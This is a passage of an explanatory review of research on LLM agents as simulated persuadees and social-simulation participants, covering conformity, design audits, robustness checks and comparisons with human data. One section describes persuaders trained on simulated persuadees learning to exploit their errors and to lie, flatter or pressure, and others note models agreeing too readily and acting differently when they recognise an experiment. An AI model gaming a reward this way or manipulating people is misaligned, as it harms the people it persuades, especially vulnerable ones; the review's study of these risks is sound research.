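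A model's role also affects how easily it is persuaded. When Chen and colleagues had the models predict the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster, all eight became harder to persuade.

Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, compared how people and language models respond to social pressure. Participants rated a political statement, saw how others had responded and could change their rating. Twelve open models then simulated 341 of these participants. Among people, the correlation between how far their rating was from the others' and how much they changed it was about 0.32. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, often near 0.5, which suggests that the models conform more than people do.

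Random variation could account for some of this. The models ran at a temperature of 1.2, and an unusually high or low first answer tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nothing happens in between. When other people's ratings are near the middle, this shift looks like conformity. A control run that repeated the question without showing the others' ratings would separate conformity from random variation.

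Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) had already found that models' ratings of persuasiveness did not match human results well. In the study, 3,832 people wrote arguments or rated claims before and after reading an argument. Anthropic suggested that models may favour their own writing, agree too readily or misjudge social situations. Only three people rated each argument, and most changed their rating by one point or not at all. The human scores were therefore noisy, and even a perfect simulation would have matched them imperfectly.

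### An average that matches: eating less meat

The most favourable result comes from *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (Ahnert, Wurth and colleagues, 2025). A persuader agent tried to convince another agent to eat less meat over five rounds. The persuadee played either a progressive, well-off young woman in a city or a conservative, low-income older man in the countryside. Before each reply, it filled in a questionnaire that researchers had already used with people. The program then removed the answers from the persuadee's memory so they could not influence the conversation.

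After 200 conversations per persona, the agents' average answers were close to published human averages on most of six measures, including attitudes to eating less meat and the intention to do so. But the comparison measured opinions rather than changes in opinion, so agents with typical views about meat could still respond to arguments in an untypical way. The average also combined two personas chosen to be opposites. If one scores 6 out of 7 and the other 2, their average of 4 could match the human average even if few people resemble either of them.

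The opposite personas probably also explain why attitude and intention were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.96. Ahnert and colleagues note that correlations this high are uncommon in human data.

One result does concern change. The older man's intention to eat less meat fell in the first rounds and began to rise after about the third. Researchers have observed a similar backlash in people, and a persuadee that agreed with everything would not produce it. But a model given a stubborn persona could produce it by acting out a stereotype of resistance. A better test would be to show the same messages to real people who resemble the persona. Ahnert and colleagues expect persuasion to work less well on people, because language models are built to be agreeable. They recommend using agents to find promising strategies and then testing those strategies on people.

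### A different persuadee, a different winner

A persuadee can also be too hard to persuade. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The study tested whether persuaders plan what to say using theory of mind, the ability to understand behaviour through what others know and want.

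The persuader had to win support for one of three proposals. The persuadee did not know four of the nine facts about the proposals' effects. A rational persuadee that learned two particular facts would choose the persuader's proposal, but one that knew all nine would choose a different proposal. The persuader therefore had to work out which facts to reveal. It could see what the persuadee knew and valued in the "revealed" version, but had to ask or guess in the "hidden" version.

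The first persuadee was a bot that followed fixed rules. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored everything except facts about the proposals. In a second experiment, people took the persuadee's role with values the researchers assigned. In a third, people followed their own values. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

| Persuadee | Hidden: human persuaders | Hidden: o3 | Revealed: human persuaders | Revealed: o3 |
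|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

In the revealed version, o3 did better than human persuaders with the bot and both kinds of human persuadee. In the hidden version, human persuaders did clearly better than o3 with the bot, but o3 had a higher success rate with both kinds of human persuadee. Neither of o3's leads in the hidden version was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that o3 is better at persuading people when it has to find out what they want.

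The bot exaggerated the human persuaders' advantage. When people with assigned values replaced the bot, the gap between human persuaders and o3 moved by 40 percentage points in o3's favour. A rough calculation from the published rates and numbers of games gives a standard error of about 11 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for some people having played several games.

The researchers also worked out how the bot would have responded to the facts that persuaders revealed to people. In the hidden version with assigned values, the bot would have chosen the persuader's proposal in 2 per cent of games with either kind of persuader, whereas people chose it in 34 per cent of games with one kind and 51 per cent with the other. People almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the bot's choice, and in 19 per cent of games they chose a better one.

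Some of the difference came from how the bot was programmed. When two proposals seemed equally good, the bot always kept its first choice, whereas people could accept the one the persuader wanted. People also volunteered information that the bot gave only when asked, which helped o3 because it asked few questions. The researchers excluded games in which a person's first choice did not fit that person's values, about half of the total. The remaining people reasoned most like the bot at the start, but they still responded differently.

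### Why agents respond differently

The usual explanation is that a model that has learned to go along with users may also go along with a persuader. The repetition test fits this explanation, but other results do not. GLM-4.7 rejected most replies, including many that had changed people's minds. Pohl and colleagues also compared versions of one model from different stages of training, and later versions were not consistently better or worse at imitating people. They suggest that asking a model whether its opinion has changed may itself prompt a change, which could also explain why models change their answers so often.

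Another likely cause is the pull of the model's prior, already seen in the belief-cascade study, when that prior leans left. The results on voting rights for felons fit this, and Moore and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models are sometimes easier to persuade of liberal positions. But not every asymmetry is political. Pohl and colleagues showed half of their participants a statement in favour of a basic income and the other half a statement against it. People's support fell by similar amounts with either wording, 0.43 and 0.36 points. Among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, support fell by 0.54 points with the statement in favour and by only 0.05 with the one against. A left-leaning prior does not explain why the wording mattered, and agreeableness should have had the opposite effect, with the statement in favour raising support relative to the one against.

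Agents also have nothing at stake when they concede a point. A real shop owner who is wrong about the charge may lose customers and have to lay off staff, but the agent only has a sentence in its prompt about customers collecting tables. In PersuasionTrace, the 106 people who discussed decisions from their own lives would have to live with the results, whereas an agent whose persona describes such a decision will never have to carry it out.

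An agent also has no identity to protect. Someone who has campaigned against the charge with other shopkeepers may reject a good argument because accepting it would mean letting the others down. This could help explain why many people don't change their minds at all and why agents give too few extreme answers. A stated limitation of the Bayesian persuadee is that it does not model such threats to identity or the trust that builds up between people.

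Forgetting matters mostly after the conversation, when people lose track of arguments, hear opposing ones and return to old habits. Noels and colleagues describe experiments in three countries in which conversations with AI changed voters' preferences, but the effects only partly lasted beyond a month. If the program keeps the whole conversation in the prompt, an agent has every argument in full each time it answers. Nothing happens to it between calls that could make a new opinion fade. A researcher can delete old messages, but this removes all their content at once, whereas people tend to remember the conclusion and forget the reasons.

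There is more direct evidence for the differences than for these causes. An experiment could test a cause by changing only that factor, for example by running the same conversation with and without the earlier messages in the agents' prompts.

### Errors that cancel and errors that change the ranking

Independent errors do little harm if the researcher only needs an average. If each agent's answer differs from that of the person it represents by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 400 agents will be off by about 1 point (20/√400). However, agents with the same backbone model share some errors, and adding more agents does not remove those.

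Shared errors can still cancel in a comparison. In this invented example, three persuaders use different methods to win support for the charge, and their effects on two faulty persuadees are measured in points.

| Persuader's method | Effect on people | Persuadee that is 5 points too easy | Persuadee that gives in to repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Personal story | 6 | 11 | 6 |
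| Repeating the claim | 1 | 6 | 12 |

The persuadee that is too easily persuaded by the same amount under every method gets all three effects wrong but ranks the methods correctly. Subtracting its answers in a control conversation would remove the error if those answers were raised by the same amount. The other persuadee gets two of the three effects right but ranks the wrong method first. Running it a thousand times would make the researcher more confident in that ranking without correcting it.

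If every persuader argues for each claim half the time and against it half the time, a left-leaning prior in the simulated persuadees helps and hurts them all roughly equally. If one persuader argues more often for liberal positions, the prior will make it look more skilful than it is. A bias toward neutral views distorts averages less on topics where people are evenly divided, but it hides the people with strong views, who may be the ones a campaign most needs to understand.

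An agent that gets people's average response right may be good enough for estimating how a whole town's support will change, if the researcher starts from real opinions. It may still be useless for choosing between two leaflets or predicting which residents will be persuaded.

### Training a persuader on a faulty persuadee

The errors become more dangerous when a developer uses a simulated persuadee to train a persuader. Training rewards whatever raises the persuadee's reported belief, so the persuader learns to exploit the persuadee's mistakes as readily as to make good arguments. A persuader could earn high rewards by repeating one sentence to the prompted models in PersuasionTrace.

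Selection alone can cause this, even if the errors are random. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 messages whose real effects on people have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the simulated persuadee adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points. If both are normally distributed, the simulated scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best message will typically score about 16 points above average. Only 9/25 of that advantage is real, so the message will be about 6 points better than average with people, and the other 10 points come from simulation error. Training can make the overestimate larger, because the persuader keeps adjusting its messages to find weaknesses in the simulated persuadee that no ordinary message would have exposed.

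Sometimes a persuader trained on simulated persuadees just doesn't work on people. Worse, it may learn to lie, flatter or apply pressure because the simulated persuadee never gets angry, checks a fact or walks away. Some of those tactics will also work on real people, especially lonely or anxious ones.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues warn against optimising persuaders on simulated persuadees that do not respond as people do. Training on a more realistic persuadee is also dangerous, because the persuader would learn to manipulate real people more effectively. Moore and colleagues recommend limits on the persuader's tactics, human oversight and tests for deception whenever such a persuadee is used for training.

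## Testing whether a result comes from the design

A simulated persuadee may also change its mind because the design steers it that way. Suppose the shop owner's prompt adds that people in this city often change their minds when they hear a good argument. The persuader argues for the charge, the owner's support rises, and the researcher reports that the arguments worked. But the prompt had already described this outcome, so the agent may only have been following the prompt.

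To test whether the sentence caused the rise in support, the researcher can delete it and run the experiment again. If support rises by about the same amount, the sentence made little difference. If the rise disappears, the experiment measured how well the backbone model follows instructions. A third version, which says that people in this city rarely change their minds, shows how much changing the sentence alone affects the result. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) uses the same kind of test because a pattern alone does not show its cause, and also checks whether the effect holds with other models and wordings.

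### Six requirements

*The PIMMUR Principles* sets out six requirements for simulations that researchers use to learn about people: profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism.

The profile principle requires agents to differ in background, values or ways of thinking. A study violates it if all 200 residents have the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". If they all come to support the charge, the consensus is one model's opinion counted 200 times. The study can fix this by giving each resident a persona drawn from realistic data, and perhaps by using several backbone models.

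Under the interaction principle, agents must respond to what other agents actually say or do. A researcher who writes in the shop owner's prompt that eight of ten neighbours support the charge has chosen the amount of social pressure, because those neighbours don't exist in the simulation. The researcher should instead create the neighbours as agents and let them talk to the owner.

Memory means that an agent carries what it has heard from one round to the next. A program that starts every round with a blank prompt violates this principle, and keeping the conversation or a running summary of it fixes the problem. A study in which agents read a single leaflet once doesn't need this kind of memory, but the audit counts every single-round design as a violation.

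Minimal control allows only the instructions that the simulation needs. An instruction should go if the program would still run without it but the finding would probably vanish. "Reply in one to three sentences" is harmless, but "Give way when the other person makes a good point" should go. Personality traits are acceptable, and so is a stronger instruction if it is the subject of the study. For example, a researcher studying the responses of stubborn owners may tell them to be stubborn.

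An agent meets the unawareness principle if it can't tell what the researcher is testing. The question "Has this conversation changed your mind about the charge?" reveals the purpose. It is safer to ask the agent to rate the charge along with several other city plans.

Any claim about humans needs human data to show that it is realistic. A study of agents playing shop owners fails this test if its only evidence is that their opinions converge as a mathematical model of opinion predicts. Researchers can fix this by giving real shop owners the same arguments and comparing their opinions with the agents'.

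### How often published simulations meet them

The audit against these principles began with a search of four databases for papers from December 2022 to May 2026. Language models screened the 2,575 records, which left 350 papers describing 576 simulations. In the September 2026 version of the audit, 91.1 per cent of the simulations broke at least one principle and only 14 (2.4 per cent) met all six. The rest were not described fully enough to judge.

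| Principle | All simulations that complied | Persuasion and debate |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 85.4% | 94.4% |
| Interaction | 92.6% | 100% |
| Memory | 83.5% | 87.5% |
| Minimal control | 46.7% | 5.9% |
| Unawareness | 37.7% | 23.5% |
| Realism | 36.1% | 38.9% |

These rates leave out cases with missing information, so the true rates are probably lower. The 91.1 per cent is less damning than it sounds, because breaking one principle doesn't make a finding false, and if the six principles were unrelated, simulations with these overall pass rates would meet all of them only about 4 per cent of the time. Some of the rules are also easy to meet. A simulation meets the profile principle if its agents have any one of six kinds of attribute. A role counts, so labelling one agent the persuader and the other the persuadee would be enough.

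The audit includes 18 studies of persuasion and debate, 17 of which could be judged. Their rates correspond to 1 study for minimal control and 4 for unawareness, so one study more or less would change either rate by about 6 percentage points.

To test unawareness, the team gave each simulation's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, and asked them what the researcher was studying. The models were right in 65.2 per cent of cases overall, and in about 71 per cent for persuasion and debate.

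### Five simulations rebuilt

The team then rebuilt five published simulations to test whether their findings held. All five had public code and violated either minimal control or unawareness, so they are not a random sample of the 576.

#### Fake news

In the fake-news simulation, 30 agents with different ages and personalities talked for 20 rounds. Two of them started with a false news story. In each round, every agent talked to three others, updated its memory and stated whether it believed the story. The original prompt told agents that humans often show confirmation bias and that they should too, by trusting information that fitted their existing beliefs and doubting the rest.

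At the end, 56.1 per cent of agents believed the story with this instruction, compared with 32.8 per cent without it. The difference of 23 percentage points has a 95 per cent interval from about 12 to 35, and a difference of 16 points remained when the team reworded the prompts. This is good evidence that the instruction produced part of the original result. The transcripts also support this conclusion, since agents repeated the instruction in their reasoning and then endorsed the story. Without the instruction, they asked for independent verification, and in nearly all runs with a false scientific claim, every agent rejected the claim within five rounds.

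However, the paper's claim that the spread of belief largely collapsed is an overstatement. Belief started at two agents in 30, or 6.7 per cent, and still grew about fivefold without the instruction, so slightly more than half of the original growth remained. It is also odd that the instruction increased belief at all, since an agent that doubts whatever contradicts its beliefs should not be especially easy to convince of a new story. Perhaps the mention of human bias led the model to play someone gullible. If so, a researcher can't predict the effect of a steering sentence from its meaning and has to test it.

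#### Friends and enemies

Social balance theory predicts that groups of three settle into stable patterns, such as three friends, or two friends with a common enemy. In the original simulation, each agent read in its prompt who liked whom and chose whether its new opinion of another agent would be negative or positive. The agents often mentioned the theory by name in their reasoning.

In the rebuilt version, three agents with different personalities chatted, worked out for themselves who liked whom, and described their opinions in their own words. A program then scored each description as positive or negative. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7 per cent in the original version to 34.4 per cent in the rebuilt one, with 640 runs of each. An agent that was friends with two agents who disliked each other often remarked on the awkwardness but kept both friendships.

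The team also introduced the changes in stages. Adding interaction alone made almost no difference. The figure fell by 14 points with varied profiles and by 26 points once the unawareness changes were added. The team concluded that the agents had been acting out a theory they recognised. That may be right, but the unawareness changes also removed information. An agent that wanted balance would find it harder to achieve if it had to guess who disliked whom. The new way of scoring opinions could also have lowered the figure. A cleaner test would keep the explicit relationships and disguise only the theory, for instance by describing trade links between companies.

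#### Rumours, herds and networks

In the third simulation, a chain of 15 agents was told to relay a message as accurately as possible. Without that instruction, the meaning drifted faster. The paper reports that this result did not differ significantly from the result of telling agents to be as inaccurate as possible. But those two versions may well differ, because the estimated gap between them was four times as large as the gap the paper counts as an effect, though measured much less precisely.

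The fourth tested whether an agent changes its answer to a question when others disagree. The original prompt listed the other agents' answers. In the rebuilt version, the agent had to learn them through conversation, and it changed its answer less often. The odds of a change were 1.54 times as high in the original design, which would raise a rate of 30 per cent to about 40 per cent.

The finding on network growth largely held up. Agents joined a network one at a time and chose whom to befriend, and a few became very popular. The original prompt listed how many friends everybody had, whereas the rebuilt version had newcomers chat with each member before choosing. Both produced similarly unequal networks, although the estimates are too rough to rule out a moderate difference. The rebuilt version takes almost 45,000 conversations with 300 agents, and would have needed about 3 million with the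 original population of 2,500.

Most of these results weakened rather than disappeared, although the abstract describes the reported effects as often vanishing or reversing. The reproductions used older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, so the effect sizes may differ in current models.

### Checking the audit

Language models did much of the coding, so their judgement needs checking too. The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa:

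$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. When the models screened papers for the audit, they agreed with humans on 97.0 per cent of a sample of 100, against 67.3 per cent expected by chance. This gives a very high kappa of 0.91.

The six models agreed only moderately with human coders on minimal control. Across the 33 simulations that both coded, kappas ranged from 0.24 to 0.61 and averaged 0.49. The models often treated personality traits as steering, even though their instructions listed personas as acceptable. They also disagreed with each other, with GPT-5.6 passing 5.9 per cent of the persuasion and debate studies on minimal control and Gemini 3.7 Flash passing 82.4 per cent.

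The final rate of 5.9 per cent is therefore a weak estimate. The test may also be hard to apply to persuasion studies, because a persuader needs a goal. An instruction to win support for the charge tells the agent how to behave, but the experiment cannot run without it. Giving the persuadee the same instruction would be a serious flaw, so the two prompts should be judged separately.

The recognition test has a similar weakness. It required the models to look for a replication of a social experiment and name the phenomenon the user was "studying on you", wording that reveals there is an experiment. In a persuasion study, the answer may also be obvious from the persuader's goal, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model recognised a particular study. The paper reports that recognition rose from 50.8 per cent with older models and treats this as evidence that stronger models make the problem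 worse. But the older models were tested on a different and much smaller set of papers, which could explain the rise.

Even if an agent does recognise an experiment, its behaviour may not change. To show that recognition has an effect, a researcher has to vary whether the agent recognises the experiment and compare what it does. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) did this for a set of classic psychological effects, using 41,904 trials. Some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and another never appeared. In the 51/100 variant of the guessing game that Pan and colleagues ran in AgentScope, the average answer fell by almost half once the prompt named the famous game. Recognition can therefore change behaviour a great deal, but the size of the change has to be measured for each experiment.

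*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) argues that the prompt should state what the researcher is varying and which values it can take, and tests this on models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. Without this information, if one group of agents reads about a charge of 5 euros and another about 15, those that see the higher price may assume that the city is richer or its traffic worse, so the two groups differ in more than the price. Disclosing the design makes sense when a model predicts what people would do, but less sense when it plays someone being persuaded, since a real shop owner doesn't know that a researcher drew the price at random. Running the simulation with and without the disclosure shows whether it affects the result.

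### The same persona in another format

A design can meet all six principles and still give a result that depends on trivial details. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (May 2026) argued that no claim should be stronger than the reruns support. Their main example is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

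Every agent had the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise its points. Only the format of the persona description varied, between a short paragraph, a bullet list and a table. With GPT-5.2, changing the paragraph to a bullet list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points. With DeepSeek V3.2, cooperation changed by about 1 point. In a larger study that followed in October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2's cooperation fell by 75.2 points, from 98.2 to 23.0 per cent.

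The table shows how many percentage points the same format change shifted cooperation in two settings. In one, the agent played against four simple programs, such as one that always defects. In the other, it played against an agent with the same model and persona.

| Backbone model | Against simple programs (average) | Against another agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 |
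| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 |

The paragraph and the bullet list differ slightly in meaning, because the paragraph describes a participant with certain aims and the list turns those aims into commands. But the table used almost the same words as the list, and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 97 per cent of the time when given the table, so the format itself must have mattered.

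The bullet list had a larger effect on three of the four models when they played against another agent, probably because one defection provokes another. But for GPT-5.2, replacing the paragraph with the table changed cooperation by 59 points against the simple programs and by only 1 point between two agents. A researcher who tested only pairs of agents would have thought the two formats equivalent. In a persuasion study, it is therefore worth testing each wording both with a fixed series of messages and in a live conversation.

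Changes to the wording of the game had smaller effects. Describing defection as exploiting the other person raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points, and showing past rounds in a different format changed it by at most 6.

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. When the personas changed from bullet points to prose, GPT-5.2 agents took the same kind of action 99.7 per cent of the time, but replied to or reposted the same author only 55.1 per cent of the time. Two runs with identical prompts might also differ, so the second figure is hard to interpret without that comparison. The assortativity of the agents' interactions was 0.194 lower with prose, which is better evidence that the format affected the result.

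Findings about robustness also need repeating, because a setting that seems safe to ignore in one audit may matter in the next. In the May version, showing GPT-5.2 agents 10 posts instead of 5 raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277, while how often agents were active made no significant difference. In the October version, the number of posts had almost no effect, but activity had a clear effect. Both versions used 30 runs per condition.

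Some results hold up when the prompt changes. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* asked models to play a survey respondent, to predict the respondent's answer, or simply to take part, and its main findings held each time. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), the main effects had the same direction under three wordings of a persona, though their sizes varied. *Stable Personas* (2026) had agents play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms and found that the style of prompt explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in scores. But the personas ranged from mild to severe, and such a wide range makes any other influence look small. For the moderate personas, the average self-rating was 15.1 with one format and 21.1 with another. Researchers comparing two moderate groups could easily mistake a gap of that size for a finding.

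### Agent, interaction and system

A robustness audit reruns a simulation with small changes to the wording, model or design to see whether the finding still holds. Ye and colleagues propose a scheme called TRAILS, which sorts the possible changes into three levels. The agent level covers an agent's backbone model, persona and memory, and how it updates its beliefs. The interaction level includes who speaks first, what actions are available and when the persuader steps in. The system level covers the network, the feed, and the size and mix of the population. Changes that only present the same information differently, such as putting it in a bullet list, form a separate group.

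When changing a setting changes the result, the interpretation depends on whether that setting has a counterpart in real life. If the exemption wins over the shop owner only when the neighbours already support the charge, that may be a real condition, and the researcher should include it in the claim. Ye and colleagues call such a claim scope-limited. If the exemption works only when the persona is written as a bullet list, the claim is implementation-sensitive, because the persona's format has no real-life counterpart. A claim that holds across all the settings tested is robust, and one based on too few or too noisy runs is inconclusive.

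No study can test every design choice, so the amount of testing should depend on how the results will be used. A simulation used only to suggest ideas needs a few reruns with other prompts and models. One used to explain why opinions change needs more, and one used to advise a city on what to do needs the most.

### An audit plan for the shop owner

Suppose the researcher wants to claim that offering an exemption for furniture collections raises agents' support for the charge by at least 5 points more than idle chat does. Every persona has two ten-message conversations, one with the offer and one with idle chat, and the difference between the two is one observation. Before the first run, the researcher writes down the claim and the following plan.

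| Part of the audit | What the researcher runs |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Five versions of the persuadee's prompt: the original, two rewordings, a bullet list and a table |
| Models | Four backbone models from different companies for the persuadee, with the persuader's model unchanged |
| Steering | The original prompt with each of two optional sentences deleted in turn |
| Recognition | One version that announces a persuasion experiment, and one that hides the probe among other questions |
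| Agent, interaction and system | A shorter memory, the owner speaking first, and a neighbour joining the conversation |

The paraphrases and models make 20 combinations. The other seven changes, each tried on two models, add 14.

The number of reruns depends on how much the observations vary. A pilot with 30 personas, which the researcher leaves out of the final results, gives their standard deviation $s$. For a 95 per cent interval that extends 4 points either side of the estimate, each combination needs about

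$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{4}\right)^2$$

personas. If $s$ is 20 points, that is 96, so the researcher uses 100. The whole plan then takes 6,800 conversations. With two belief probes in each, they need about 82,000 model calls, or 43 minutes at 32 calls per second. More reruns make the estimate for one wording more precise, but only more wordings can show how much the wording matters.

The stopping rule is to run exactly this number, whatever the early results look like. Checking the results five times and stopping at the first significant one would raise the chance of a false alarm from 5 to about 14 per cent. If the pilot calls for more than 250 personas, the researcher runs 250 and accepts a wider interval. The researcher adds no new paraphrases after seeing the results, because with enough paraphrases, one will give the hoped-for result.

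A combination supports the claim if its whole interval is above 5 points, and counts against it if the whole interval is below 5. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Requiring all 20 estimates to be above 5 would be too strict. Even if the true effect were 8 points everywhere, at least one estimate would fall below 5 by chance about three times in four, assuming independent errors.

If every wording supports the claim on three models and counts against it on the fourth, the researcher can claim the result for those three models but not for agents in general. If the bullet list alone reverses the result, the claim fails, even if the original prompt supported it strongly. If the effect disappears when the owner can tell that it is in a persuasion experiment, the researcher should find out which version of the owner real shop owners resemble, but can't do that with an audit. If all four models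 give in more easily than people do, the result will still pass every test in the plan.

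## Comparing a simulation with human data

Only human data can show whether agents give in more easily than people do. The realism principle in the PIMMUR audit requires such data, but a simulation can match people in some ways and not in others. Larooij and Törnberg borrow the standard of operational validity from older simulation research, which requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its purpose across the cases where researchers intend to use it. If researchers use a simulation to choose between two leaflets, its agents therefore have to respond to leaflets as people do, but it matters much less whether they write like real residents.

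### Five things to compare

Suppose a city has two leaflets about its charge on cars. One explains the exemption for furniture collections, and the other describes the benefits for air quality. Researchers randomly divide residents into three equal groups, which receive one of the leaflets or none, and do the same with agents that play those residents. These are invented results for support on a scale from 0 to 100:

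| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average support across all three groups | 42 | 42 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 24 | 9 |
| Average with no leaflet | 38 | 40 |
| Average with the exemption leaflet | 46 | 42 |
| Average with the air-quality leaflet | 42 | 44 |
| Effect of the exemption leaflet | +8 | +2 |
| Effect of the air-quality leaflet | +4 | +4 |
| Effect of the exemption leaflet a month later | +3 | +2 |

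The overall averages match exactly, and no group's average is off by more than 4 points. But the effect of a leaflet is the difference between two averages, so errors in opposite directions add up. The agents' average is 2 points too high without a leaflet and 4 points too low with the exemption leaflet, so the simulation shows only a quarter of that leaflet's real effect. It also ranks the leaflets in the wrong order, so the city would print the less effective one.

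The agents also vary less than people do, which can hide the error in the size of their effect. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation to compare studies that use different scales. This gives 0.33 for people and 0.22 for agents, so an effect that is only a quarter of the human one appears to be two thirds of it.

Changes over time need a separate comparison. The effect on people falls from 8 points to 3 within a month, whereas the effect on agents stays at 2 because nothing happens to them between measurements. A researcher who compared only the later figures would think the agents were nearly right. Averages can also obscure differences between individuals. In PersuasionTrace, most people either barely moved or moved a long way.

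*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* describes work by Bisbee and colleagues (2024), who compared answers generated by ChatGPT with the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The average opinions were similar, but the two datasets sometimes led to opposite conclusions about how respondents' characteristics related to their opinions.

### A test of changes to a news feed

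Human data is most useful when it covers the intervention that performs best in the simulation. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) used OASIS to study how a platform could get its users to engage more with reliable news. It compared three interventions but had human data for only one, and not for the one that performed best.

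The simulation had 15,000 agents, each with an age, a gender, an education level and a user name, all running on GPT-4o-mini. At each of 20 steps, an agent received a feed of 40 real Twitter posts and could like, comment, repost or follow. In the condition with unchanged feeds, only about half of the feeds contained a news post. In the other four conditions, news posts replaced randomly chosen posts, so the feed stayed the same length.

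| Feed | News actions per step | News as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Two added, shown under a celebrity's name | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Four news posts added | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added and moved to first and third place | 1.618 | 40.8% |

The agents could not write their own posts, and every feed came from a fixed collection, so the thousands of agents had little or no influence on each other and were more like separate readers than a society.

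The analysis covers 13,835 agents because the team excluded those that never acted. That left 2,447 agents in the control group and 2,827 to 2,878 in each of the others. If every group started with about 3,000, the control group lost 18 per cent and the others lost 4 to 6 per cent. Excluding participants for their behaviour during an experiment can bias the results, but the effect here was probably small. The excluded agents took no news actions, so including them would lower every average slightly, and the control group's by the largest proportion.

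Moving news to the top worked so well because the agents mostly responded to whatever came first. In the unchanged feed, the first three posts received 70 per cent of all actions. Agents responded to 85 per cent of the ordinary posts in first place but to 0.7 per cent of those in eleventh place or lower. News posts in first place received an average of 0.94 actions, about the same as the 0.99 for other posts there.

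People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, while the language model receives all 40 posts in one prompt. Models often respond more to text in some parts of a long prompt than in others. Li and colleagues therefore warn against taking the size of this effect literally and suggest separating a post's rank in the feed from its place in the prompt. For example, the program could list the posts in random order and label each with its rank.

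The celebrity result has a different weakness. The system prompt told agents they might see posts from celebrities marked as verified, which drew attention to the feature the researchers were testing.

### What the human comparison supports

Li and colleagues compared the effect of the added posts with results from a field experiment by Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), who increased the amount of news in people's YouTube recommendations. The two studies differ in platform and length, and also in outcome, because Yu and colleagues measured which videos people watched rather than likes or comments. To put the results on one scale, Li and colleagues divided the increase in news's share of what people watched, or agents responded to, by the increase in its share of what they were shown.

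| | People on YouTube | Agents, two posts added | Agents, four posts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in news shown (percentage points) | 11.99 | 4.93 | 9.86 |
| Increase in news watched or responded to (percentage points) | 16.29 | 6.55 | 10.98 |
| Ratio | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

Somebody who clicked on posts at random would have a ratio of 1, because the share of news among their clicks would rise as fast as its share of the feed. The ratio for four added posts is closer to 1 than to the human ratio, though Li and colleagues call the ratios closely aligned.

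The match is also fragile because it depends on how one calculates the amount of news that people were shown. Yu and colleagues reported an increase of 8.73 points, which would make the human ratio 1.87. Li and colleagues sensibly recalculated the increase from the public data to treat both studies the same way, and got 11.99 points.

The comparison supports the modest claim that adding news to a feed increases its share of what both people and these agents engage with. It gives no evidence about the top-of-feed or celebrity-name interventions, for which Li and colleagues know of no directly comparable human experiment. It also can't validate the ranking of the interventions, because two and four added posts are two doses of the same one. With more than 276,000 observations in the simulation, even the gap of 0.016 between four added posts and celebrity names is statistically significant,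 but the small margins of error apply to GPT-4o-mini and don't show how people would respond.

To test the winner, researchers would show some users news at the top of their feeds, show others the same posts at random positions in theirs, and count the same actions as in the simulation. Li and colleagues recommend making the prediction with the simulation before running the experiment.

### Four positions on simulated people

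Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that researchers can overcome the method's main problems, which include too little variety and sycophancy. Their best evidence is a study by Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 predicted the treatment effects in 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. After adjustment for measurement error, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.91. GPT-3.5 reached 0.82 and two versions of GPT-3 scored −0.09 and 0.25, so predictions improved rapidly with better models. Anthis and colleagues call the 0.91 both a correlation and the share of variation predicted. If it is a correlation, the share is its square, about 83 per cent.

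GPT-4 was forecasting how people would respond, not playing a person, so this impressive result is good evidence that a model can predict which leaflet will work better, but much weaker evidence that simulated conversations are realistic. Ordinary people scored 0.84 on the same task, so many of the effects must have been easy to guess. Hewitt and colleagues did not report how well GPT-4 did on the effects that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful. Its predictions for particular social groups were also substantially worse. A high correlation also does not show that the predicted effects were the right size, since forecasts that were all double the real effects would still correlate perfectly with them.

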